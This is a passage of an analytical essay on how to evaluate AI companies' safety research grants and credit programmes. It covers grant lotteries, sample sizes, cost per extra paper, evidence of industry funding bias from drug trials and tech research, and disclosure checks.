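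Jacob and Lefgren suggest that researchers who were refused a grant found funding elsewhere, so their study may largely compare one grant with another. It therefore doesn't show that the health institutes paid $1.7 million for one paper. The same problem could affect a study of AI safety grants. If a charity funds most of the good proposals that OpenAI rejects, OpenAI's programme will appear to add little, even though the research depends on somebody paying for it. If few other funders are interested, the same grant will add more.

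Grants to companies can have larger effects. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used the US Department of Energy's rankings of small firms that applied for research grants from 1995 to 2013. An early-stage award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, according to a 2014 draft of the study. It also increased patents and revenue, and the effects were stronger for firms that were short of money.

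The larger, second-stage grants had much less effect than the first-stage grants. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that their only measurable effect was a small increase in patents, weighted by how often other patents cite them. Almost 40% of first-stage winners did not apply for the second stage.

These results are most relevant to the security credits OpenAI gives to companies. If the recipients resemble Howell's firms, credits would probably add more at a new company that cannot afford to test its idea than at an established one such as Socket or Semgrep. But venture capital is a private benefit, so a study of security credits should count accepted fixes instead.

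An award from a famous company might also help by impressing other funders. Howell thinks this probably does not explain the American results. Santoleri et al. tested the idea directly on a European scheme that gave some firms a mark of quality but no money, and found that those firms did no better. Academics may care more about prestige than investors do, so a $1,000 award with Anthropic's name on it could still help a researcher get other support. A company claiming this benefit would need to show it separately.

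Other evidence on academic grants is more favourable than Jacob and Lefgren's. In *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, Gush, Jaffe and colleagues compared winners and losers among 1,263 proposals to New Zealand's Marsden Fund, using the reviewers' evaluations to adjust for differences in quality. The winners later published more and were cited more, according to Te Pūnaha Matatini, a New Zealand research centre. The adjustment is less reliable if the evaluations miss some of what makes a researcher productive.

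Evaluators also have to track all rejected applicants, not just those who reapply. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* describes an apparent finding that researchers who narrowly missed a grant had more citation impact when they applied again than those who had won the first time. This is probably because people whose work had gone well in the meantime were more likely to reapply. An AI company that studied only repeat applicants could be misled in the same way.

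### Drawing lots

A lottery among qualified applicants removes the head start that winners have when reviewers choose them. Reviewers reject the weak proposals, then a random draw determines which of the others get money. With enough people in the draw, winners and losers will start out alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured.

New Zealand's Health Research Council began awarding some grants this way in 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers and received 1.06 times as many citations. But the plausible range for papers ran from 0.67 to 1.39, so the grants could have cut output by a third or raised it by nearly 40%. An increase of 7%, like the one in the American health study, is well within that range. Philip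 Clarke, one of the researchers, calls the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept, according to HERC, an Oxford research centre that took part.

A much larger test is under way in Britain. The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery for its small research grants since 2022. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (British Academy, 2025) reports that the trial will run until 2028, partly because three years was too short to measure the results of two-year grants. About 60% of applicants pass the quality check and enter the draw. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards of up to £10,000 from more than 1,200 applications. If 60% qualified again, about 480 applicants lost the draw in that round alone and can be compared with the winners.

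The British programme's grants are the closest in size to the smaller AI safety grants. Its results will still need careful interpretation, because a historian may need £10,000 to visit an archive, while a machine learning researcher with a university job may be able to cover the cost of a few thousand test questions without a grant. The number of applicants rose by about 70% after the academy introduced the lottery.

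In the Austrian survey, 42 of 52 winners (81%) thought a partial lottery was an acceptable way to award the scheme's grants, compared with 105 of 185 unfunded applicants (57%). A company could make a lottery easier to accept by telling applicants who lose the draw that their proposals had qualified for it.

A researcher who lost the draw could still pay to use Claude through the API, get credits from OpenAI for a different model, or apply again the next month. The lottery would therefore measure the effect of offering free credits, not of having access to a model, which is the right measure for a company deciding whether to continue its programme. Evaluators should keep all applicants in their original groups, even if some who lost win a later draw, because moving these persistent applicants into the winning group would again give that group a head start.

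### How many awards a test needs

Suppose half of qualified applicants would publish without a grant, and the funder wants to know whether a grant raises that to 65%. Let p₁ be 0.5 and p₂ be 0.65. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 167

A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 170. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, which is the chance that the test would wrongly show an effect if grants did nothing. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance that the test would detect a real 15-point rise.

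OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, with its 28 research awards, is far too small to measure the effect of grants by comparing winners with losers. With 28 of each, a test would detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who publish only about one time in five. The share would have to rise to about 83% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing only narrow winners and losers would be even less informative, because it would exclude most of the 28 recipients. It makes more sense to examine each project closely and ask what the recipient would have done without the grant.

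A credit programme as large as Anthropic's could use a lottery to compare larger groups. If 400 applicants a month were acceptable and the company had credits for half of them, one month's lottery would give credits to 200 people and leave 200 without them for comparison. This would not require extra credits, since the company would have had to turn away 200 acceptable applicants anyway. It would only have to pay for tracking what both groups published.

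An evaluation shouldn't rely on a survey to find out what applicants published. In an Austrian evaluation, 62% of winners responded but only 29% of unfunded applicants did. If unfunded applicants who had published were more likely to respond than those who hadn't, the grants would look less useful than they were. Searching public records for every applicant's papers, using the same method for both groups, avoids this problem.

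### What an extra paper costs

Suppose a company gives 100 people $1,000 each in credits, and this raises the share who publish from 50% to 55%. If each of the five additional people publishes one paper, then:

cost per extra paper = $100,000 ÷ 5 = $20,000

Dividing the $100,000 by all 55 papers understates the cost of each extra paper, at about $1,800, because it counts papers that would have been written without the grants. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed five-point rise. A smaller rise would make each extra paper more expensive and be much harder to detect.

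| Share who publish | Cost per extra paper | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 51% | $100,000 | About 39,000 |
| Rises from 50% to 55% | $20,000 | About 1,600 |
| Rises from 50% to 60% | $10,000 | About 390 |
| Rises from 50% to 65% | About $6,700 | About 170 |

A trial with 170 people in each group would therefore probably miss the five-point rise, even though $20,000 might be a good price for a useful safety paper. At 200 awards a month, Anthropic would need eight months of draws to test for a rise that small. A company that ran a smaller trial and detected no effect should report the range of effects it could not rule out, as Barnett and colleagues did, rather than conclude that credits don't work.

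The $20,000 leaves out people's time. If 1,000 people applied for the 100 awards and each spent two hours on the form, at $50 an hour, the cost would double to $40,000, before counting reviewers' time. But the credits may cost the company less than $1,000 per award, and a lottery could help estimate how much less. If applicants who lost the lottery spent an average of $250 each on the API for the same research, about a quarter of each winner's $1,000 probably replaced usage they would have paid for.

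### What a count of papers leaves out

Cost per paper gives a trivial paper the same weight as an important one. Citations help a little, but they take years to accumulate, and a few very successful papers can dominate the average. Vingre and colleagues compared how funded and unfunded applicants' work changed after the funding decision and found no robust gain in citations. Their best estimate was a rise of about a third of the average citation score, but the margin of error ran from a small loss to a gain of more than three-quarters.

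They did find that winners' later papers drew on a wider mix of fields, and that citation results varied more among the scheme's winners than among winners of the fund's ordinary grants. Funders of risky safety research should expect the same pattern, with many projects that lead nowhere and a few that matter a lot. A trial that measures only the average could miss those few projects, which may be the best reason for having the programme.

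Failed projects can also be useful. *Funding high-risk research*, by Vingre, the evaluation's lead author, argues that most monitoring systems count publications and citations but rarely what researchers learn when a project fails. A safety team that shows that a promising way of monitoring AI agents doesn't work may save ten other teams from trying it. Evaluators could ask independent experts to rate a sample of outputs from both groups, including negative results, without telling them who had a grant.

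Speed matters too, because a test of a model is more useful while people still use that model. Evaluators can count papers by funded and rejected applicants after one year and again after three. If the funded applicants are ahead after one year but the rejected ones have caught up by the third, the grant made the work happen sooner without adding to the total. Getting results sooner might be all a grant needs to achieve when the research concerns a flaw that criminals could exploit next month.

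A programme may also bring new people into the field, as OpenAI hoped its alignment grants would. To measure this, evaluators could take the applicants who had never published on safety and count how many were still working on it two years after the decision. A newcomer's first paper may be worse than an experienced researcher's work, but the newcomer may go on to write many more.

Money that recipients raise later is less convincing evidence. The Austrian fund spent €16.32 million on its scheme, and its monitoring system recorded €47.5 million in later funding, which the evaluation presents as three euros for every euro invested. But in the survey, the 12 recipients who said they had already won such funding reported a total of only about €6.2 million. Some winners didn't answer, and the evaluators think the monitoring system may include money only partly linked to the original projects.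 More importantly, people good enough to win one competitive grant are likely to win others, so estimating a grant's effect on later funding requires a comparison group, as it does for papers.

### What the companies would have to release

OpenAI's 2024 account of its security grants did not compare recipients with rejected applicants. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or any other AI company has published such a comparison elsewhere. It is also unclear whether anyone has measured the effect of free computing or API credits in this way, since all the studies above concern cash. An outside team that wanted to find out would need the following from the company:

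- every application, including the rejected ones, with its date, topic and the amount requested
- the reviewers' scores, the funding line, and any cases in which the company departed from the ranking
- for a lottery, the names of everyone in the draw and the result
- each applicant's career stage, earlier publications and other funding at the time of applying
- the amount of credit each winner used, and any later awards to winners or losers
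- the losers' own spending on the company's API, at least as a group average

The team could then search for papers, code and accepted fixes itself. Rejected applicants may not want anyone to know they applied, so the company should ask on the application form for permission to share their records in confidence, and the team should publish only totals. The British Academy has a similar arrangement with Barnett and Clarke, who are analysing its lottery as independent academics. The company and the team should also publicly agree, before the draw, on what they will count and when. Otherwise the company could wait for the results and promote whichever measure made the programme look best.

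## Testing whether the funding bends the research

A company's money can affect which questions researchers ask, which research groups grow, what those groups conclude and what they leave out. A careful reader may spot a slanted conclusion in a paper, but won't learn from it which proposals the company rejected, which rival groups ran out of money or which tests the researchers dropped. A programme can therefore fund honest, accurate papers and still leave the public with a distorted picture of the company's product.

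### What drug trials show

The strongest evidence of a funding effect comes from medicine. Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, reviewed 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The papers, published up to early 2015, compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, with a margin of error from 1.17 to 1.37. If 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored ones would. Company-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The evidence on side effects comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to support any conclusion.

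The sponsored studies looked as good as the others on the usual quality checks, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. However, their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways the reviewers think a sponsor can influence a study, such as through the framing of the question, the design, the analysis and the choice of results to report. A reader who checks only whether researchers carried out a study properly won't notice if the sponsor chose the question because it expected a favorable answer.

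Companies might also get better results because they sponsor trials of better drugs. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) accounted for this by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. A drug still looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial. For example, ScienceBlog reports that the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Three trials prove little by themselves, but the pattern held across the data, and differences in dose, length or patients did not explain it. Unpublished results were an important part of the explanation, and Oostrom thinks registering trials in advance may help.

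Researchers can also publish a trial and leave out part of what it found. The James Lind Library, which documents the history of fair tests in medicine, describes a team that compared 274 trial plans submitted to a Danish ethics committee with the reports that followed. The reports favoured outcomes according to their statistical significance and often omitted significant harms. The trial investigators denied suppressing anything. The comparison shows how results go unreported, but not how much sponsors contribute to this.

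The figure of 1.27 from drug studies does not apply to AI safety grants. Companies carried out many of those drug studies themselves, whereas someone with $1,000 in API credits designs the study alone, and the company may not hear about the result until it is published. A "favourable" result is also harder to define in AI safety research. A failed trial can end a drug's development, but a company may be hoping to learn of flaws in its model so that it can fix them before the next release.

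Quality checks can miss bias in AI research, as they can in medical research. A test of a chatbot can have a large sample, correct statistics and public code and still include only questions on which the chatbot does well. But other people can often repeat an AI test cheaply, whereas repeating a drug trial can take years.

### How a field can tilt when nobody cheats

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) describe a medical disaster that they think honest researchers helped to cause. In the late 1970s, cardiologists hoped that drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make some patients worse. Researchers around him judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which takes years to measure, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat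 became more regular, which takes days or weeks.

Drug companies looked for partners among researchers who used the quick method. With company money, these researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Other researchers adopted the method, including some without company funding, and doctors prescribed the drugs widely. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs caused tens of thousands of deaths, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. They stress that Morganroth held the same views before and after he began working with the industry, so the companies had no need to change his mind.

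Holman and Bruner simulated communities of 20 researchers to check that money could have this effect without corrupting anyone. The researchers choose between no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, and a drug, which succeeds 45%. Each has a method that makes the options look somewhat better or worse than they are. They share results, and each keeps testing whichever option looks better. When someone leaves, a newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher, most likely a productive one. The company pays for extra experiments by researchers whose methods make the drug look better than it is.

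The more of this funding there was, the less likely the community was to settle on the right answer. The funding had no such effect when everyone started with the same method, because the company then could not choose among methods. Adding a public funder that rewarded the most productive researchers made the problem worse, since company money had helped to make them productive. A public funder did better when it ignored company-funded work while judging applicants.

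A simpler example shows the arithmetic. Suppose 100 labs study whether a chatbot makes some of its users more anxious. Fifty use long interviews, which find the harm 80% of the time, and fifty use a short questionnaire, which finds it 30% of the time. If each lab does one study, 55% of studies report harm. The company then doubles the capacity of every lab that found none and leaves the others as they are. On average, the two groups grow each round by:

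interview labs: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2

questionnaire labs: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7

After five rounds, the share of studies that report harm is:

(1.2⁵ × 0.8 + 1.7⁵ × 0.3) ÷ (1.2⁵ + 1.7⁵) ≈ 37%

| Round | Studies by interview labs | Studies by questionnaire labs | Share reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 55% |
| 1 | 60 | 85 | 51% |
| 2 | 72 | 145 | 47% |
| 3 | 86 | 246 | 43% |
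| 4 | 104 | 418 | 40% |
| 5 | 124 | 710 | 37% |

Someone who counted studies would conclude that the evidence of harm was weakening, even though the chatbot has not become safer and no lab has changed its method or hidden a result.

The same example shows why a funding effect is hard to interpret. In the first round, the company funds about 45 labs, of which 10 use interviews and 35 use the questionnaire. In the next round, 41% of the funded labs report harm, compared with 66% of the others. The gap would disappear if the comparison included only labs that use the same method, but without that restriction it looks as if the money softened the funded labs' conclusions.

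The result depends on several assumptions. If all the labs used one method, or if the company picked labs at random, the share of studies reporting harm would stay at 55%. In the example, one round of funding lowers it only to 51%. If the awards raised a lab's capacity by 10% instead of doubling it, the share would be 52% after five rounds, and with a rise of 1% it would barely move. The example also assumes that each lab gets one answer per round regardless of its size, that nobody else funds the labs that found harm, and that no lab learns from the others that its method misses things.

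The example also doesn't show which method is right. If the interviews raise false alarms, the company's money moves the field closer to the truth. The problem is that the company chooses labs by their answers, so it would fund the same labs whichever method was better.

### What is known about AI research

Several recent studies measure how closely technology companies are involved in research on their products, but none tests whether a small safety grant changed what a researcher concluded. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) classified the affiliations on 58,687 papers about language technology. At least one author came from a company on 27.65% of the papers, and this share rose to more than a third in 2024. It was 35% at EMNLP, one of the top conferences, and 18% at workshops. Only 2.68% of the papers came entirely from company authors,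 so most papers with a company author were collaborations with universities or other nonprofit institutions.

These figures describe where people work, so a professor with a $100,000 grant from OpenAI counts as an academic. Bosten and Kleinberg did not examine what the papers concluded. They point out that the association behind the main conferences does not require a conflict-of-interest statement, although the same researchers must provide one when they publish in academic journals.

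#### Questions

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared the topics that company and university researchers choose. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and six American universities. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability, and also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in everyday use, such as misinformation, medical advice and persuasion. These risks appeared in 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'.

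That gap is small, and its direction varies by topic. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues counted 53 university papers and 8 company papers on misinformation. On accuracy, which includes models making things up, they counted 28 and 24, although universities had published more than twice as many papers overall. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability, 16% compared with 12%. A keyword search can miss papers that use different words, and the researchers left out the safety reports companies publish with new models.

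The comparison is between employers, so it shows what companies ask their own staff to study, and their grants may follow a different pattern. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, but since late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have put much of their new grant money into the related topics of mental health, teenagers and wellbeing. Outside grants can therefore fill a gap in a company's own research, although the company still chooses which part to fill, as with the teen call's preference for ChatGPT.

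In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They found that 49% of the papers had at least one author who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work.

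We would expect this pattern if companies prefer that researchers blame users rather than the product. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether company ties changed what scientists studied or companies chose scientists who already studied it. Three other topics, including mental health, showed no clear imbalance.

#### Growth

Company-funded AI papers get more citations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used acknowledgements to sort about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 by funding source. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, the median was 86 citations for company-funded papers, 44 for papers with other funding, and 10 for papers that named no funder.

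Companies may fund researchers who were already successful, or provide computers and data that make a paper more useful, so the numbers don't show that the money caused the citations. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and say it explains 13.3% of the variation, but the share explained is the square of the correlation, or about 2%.

Their headline finding that 12% of company-funded papers had high impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other groups, is also unreliable. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 500 if 500 of its papers have at least 500 citations each. This index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so the division favours the smallest group, the company-funded one. Company-funded research is also more insular according to the paper's title, but in the results,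 both other groups had an even stronger preference for citing papers from their own group.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues' social media study provides better evidence that support goes to a small group of researchers. For each of 1,210 scientists, they added up the years of funding from or collaboration with each company. The top 10% of scientists accounted for 79% of the total, and those who published most often in the leading journals nearly always had company ties. Such a group could spread its methods through a field in the way Holman and Bruner describe. Again, the study can't show whether the ties made the scientists prominent or their prominence attracted the companies.

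#### Conclusions and silence

The evidence on whether funding changes a study's conclusions comes mostly from individual cases. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) that companies can get the answers they prefer by choosing the statistical test. One Meta study of benefits to users counted results as significant if chance would produce them less than 10% of the time. In a later project with academics on the 2020 US election, leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. Chance would produce such a result 1.5% of the time, but the researchers corrected for the many effects they had tested and called it not significant. It would have counted as significant under the earlier study's rule.

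Correcting for many tests is normally good practice, and different teams may have had sound reasons for different rules. The example shows how much freedom researchers have, but it doesn't show that Meta exploited that freedom. The 2025 paper argues from examples, mostly about social media, and its claim that manipulation of research is "already well underway" goes further than those examples can establish for AI.

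Missing disclosures are easier to measure than bias. Of the social media papers, 49% had a company tie, but only 20% gave any sign of one. Of the 227 that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules covered. Bak-Coleman and colleagues defined ties broadly, counting earlier collaboration with company staff and money from one company even when the paper studied another's platform. Many of the researchers who didn't disclose such ties may have thought them irrelevant.

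AI policy has a similar case. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy left out company affiliations held by five of its 17 authors. The article later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying what they were. Some of the authors had helped to found the kind of companies whose regulation the article discussed, which readers would have wanted to know.

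Casper and colleagues also draw on *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which described similarities in how technology and tobacco companies influenced research. It also reported that a large majority of the computer science professors it examined had at some point worked for a large technology company or taken money from one. The tobacco industry's record is evidence that companies can use research funding to delay regulation, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic does so. The comparison also predates both companies' safety grants.

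| Study | Tie to the company | Can it show cause? | Does it cover small grants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | Companies paid for or ran the studies | Partly; better drugs could explain some of the gap | Not separately |
| Oostrom | Manufacturers sponsored the trials | More strongly, because the drugs are the same | No |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | Employment | No; it does not examine results | No |
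| Gnewuch and Ruas | Acknowledged funding of any size | No; correlation | Not separately |
| Strauss and colleagues | Employment | No; correlation | No |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026 | Employment, collaboration or funding | No; correlation | Not separately |

### What defenders of company funding can say

Researchers with company money do publish unwelcome results. Qi and Panda's OpenAI grant helped pay for research that found safety training often changes only the first few words of an answer. The industry-funded cardiologists who had relied on heartbeat measurements also helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Bak-Coleman and colleagues criticised company influence in a 2026 study, though two of them, Jevin West and Carl Bergstrom, belong to a centre that has received funding and cloud credits from Microsoft.

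These cases refute the claim that company money always buys favourable conclusions. They are weaker evidence against industrial selection, in which companies influence a field by choosing which honest researchers to support. Testing for that requires checking whether researchers keep their support after publishing bad news. Companies cancelled Winkle's contracts after he identified a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously. SecureBio, by contrast, won a second award from the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI helps to pay for, after its virology test showed an OpenAI model outscoring most of the experts. One renewal from a pooled fund doesn't settle how a single company would behave, but it is the right kind of evidence to collect.

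Another defence is that small awards create little loyalty. A professor is unlikely to risk a career for $1,000 in credits, though no study has turned up on whether awards of that size affect AI researchers' conclusions. Small awards also leave little room for industrial selection, because adding 1% to a lab's capacity hardly changes which labs dominate. The defence is weaker for a doctoral student whose whole budget for model use comes from the company, or for someone who hopes the first award will lead to a fellowship or a job.

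Small credits can also influence which questions researchers study without creating any loyalty to the funder. A researcher with $1,000 in Claude credits will test Claude, and Anthropic gives the credits only for topics it considers a high priority. If hundreds of researchers do this, the public will learn a great deal about Claude and less about rival models. This could happen even if the credits had no effect on what the researchers conclude about Claude.

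The last defence is that some research would be impossible without a company's help. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* says that OpenAI's credits made its experiments possible. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) reports that universities find it increasingly hard to examine models that companies keep closed. Even the 2025 critique by Bak-Coleman and colleagues doesn't call for a complete separation, because collaboration can give academics data they could not get otherwise.

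Meta's work with outside researchers shows what can go wrong with this access. Scientists who joined its Social Science One programme waited almost two years for data. After they had published several papers, it emerged that the data lacked nearly half of the users whose political leanings Meta had identified. In the 2020 election project, every experimental design needed Meta's approval. Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study, and the researchers did not disclose these when they published. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the experiment therefore tested a version of the platform with less harmful content than usual.

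A study on those terms may be worse than none if readers take it as proof that the product is safe in normal use. The defence is much stronger for API credits, because the researcher writes the questions and sees every answer. When the company selects the data, outsiders have nothing to check it against. A company that does this should say what it left out and whether it changed the product during the study.

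### What the company gains in reputation

A company can benefit from a grant even when the results are entirely independent. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index and gives them credit for supporting outside safety research. Grants can also bring good press, and they introduce the company to people it may want to hire.

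Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term "performative collaboration" for joint work that serves a company's goals more than it serves research. Their example is again Social Science One, which Facebook set up after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over users' data. Researchers in the field described the programme as an attempt to get favourable coverage and ease political pressure.

Wanting a better reputation is not a bad motive in itself, since the public gains if a higher grade persuades a company to spend $5 million on outside research that it would otherwise have skipped. But an announcement earns praise immediately, while the research may take years and could embarrass the company. A company can therefore improve its reputation most cheaply by announcing a large maximum, paying out less and never listing the results.

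An index can make that strategy less rewarding by basing its points for funding on what the company has paid, whether it has named the recipients and whether the recipients were free to publish. It could withhold some of the points until the final reports are public. API credits should count at less than their face value, because otherwise a company could improve its grade by giving away spare capacity.

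### Checks to run on a programme

An evaluator can use a company's existing records to test for each kind of influence. Outsiders can do parts of the checks on models and disclosure without the company's help.

| What to check | Comparison | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Funded proposals with all eligible proposals | Topics that threaten sales rarely win, even with good scores |
| Models | The funder's model with rivals in funded tests | The funder's model does better when the funder pays |
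| Results | Funded studies with similar studies by others | Fewer unfavourable results, or fewer renewals after them |
| Disclosure | The list of awards with the papers' acknowledgements | Recipients often fail to mention the award |

Suppose a company receives 300 eligible proposals, 90 of them on whether people should use its product less, and makes 20 awards. If the topic made no difference, about six awards would go to that group, and the chance of one or none would be less than 1%. If the group did win so few, the evaluator should compare reviewers' scores, since those proposals may have been weaker. This check misses people whom the call discouraged from applying, so the evaluator could also compare the funded topics with those that charities and governments support.

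For models, the evaluator should first count how many funded studies test only the funder's product. The evaluator can then apply Oostrom's method by finding studies that compare the same two models, say Claude and GPT, and checking whether Claude does better in those that Anthropic supported than in the rest. If it does, someone can rerun both sets of questions on the same versions of the models. The choice of questions would be the likely cause if the gap remains, and errors or selective reporting if it disappears.

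Reviewers should define an unfavourable result before they read the papers. It could be defined as one that would give customers a reason to use the product less or regulators a reason to restrict it. Two people who don't know who paid for the research should classify each paper separately. Detecting a difference between 40% unfavourable results in one group of papers and 60% in another would take about 95 papers per group. OpenAI's 28 security research grants are far too few to give a reliable percentage.

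A low share of unfavourable results among funded studies could come from how the company selects projects or from pressure on researchers. To distinguish the two, the evaluator should compare funded and unfunded studies that use the same method. If the difference in results disappears, the company has probably favoured certain methods, perhaps without meaning to. Renewals are a more direct test. If 15 of 20 researchers with welcome results get a second grant, compared with 5 of 20 with unwelcome ones, the company should have to explain the difference.

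Omissions are harder to find, but proposals can help reveal them, as the Danish trial plans did. An evaluator can list the tests that each recipient promised and look for them in the final report and the paper. Researchers often drop a test for good reasons, such as a model's retirement, and one sentence in the paper is enough to explain why. If a test appears in the report to the company but not in the paper, the evaluator should ask the researcher about it.

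Disclosure is the easiest thing to check if the company publishes its awards, because anyone can then see whether the recipients' papers mention them. Without such a list, most of the money may go undetected. When Bak-Coleman and West's team compared journal editors' CVs with public funding data, only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors appeared in the data. An outsider who finds no company money in a paper's acknowledgements should therefore write "none declared" rather than "independent".
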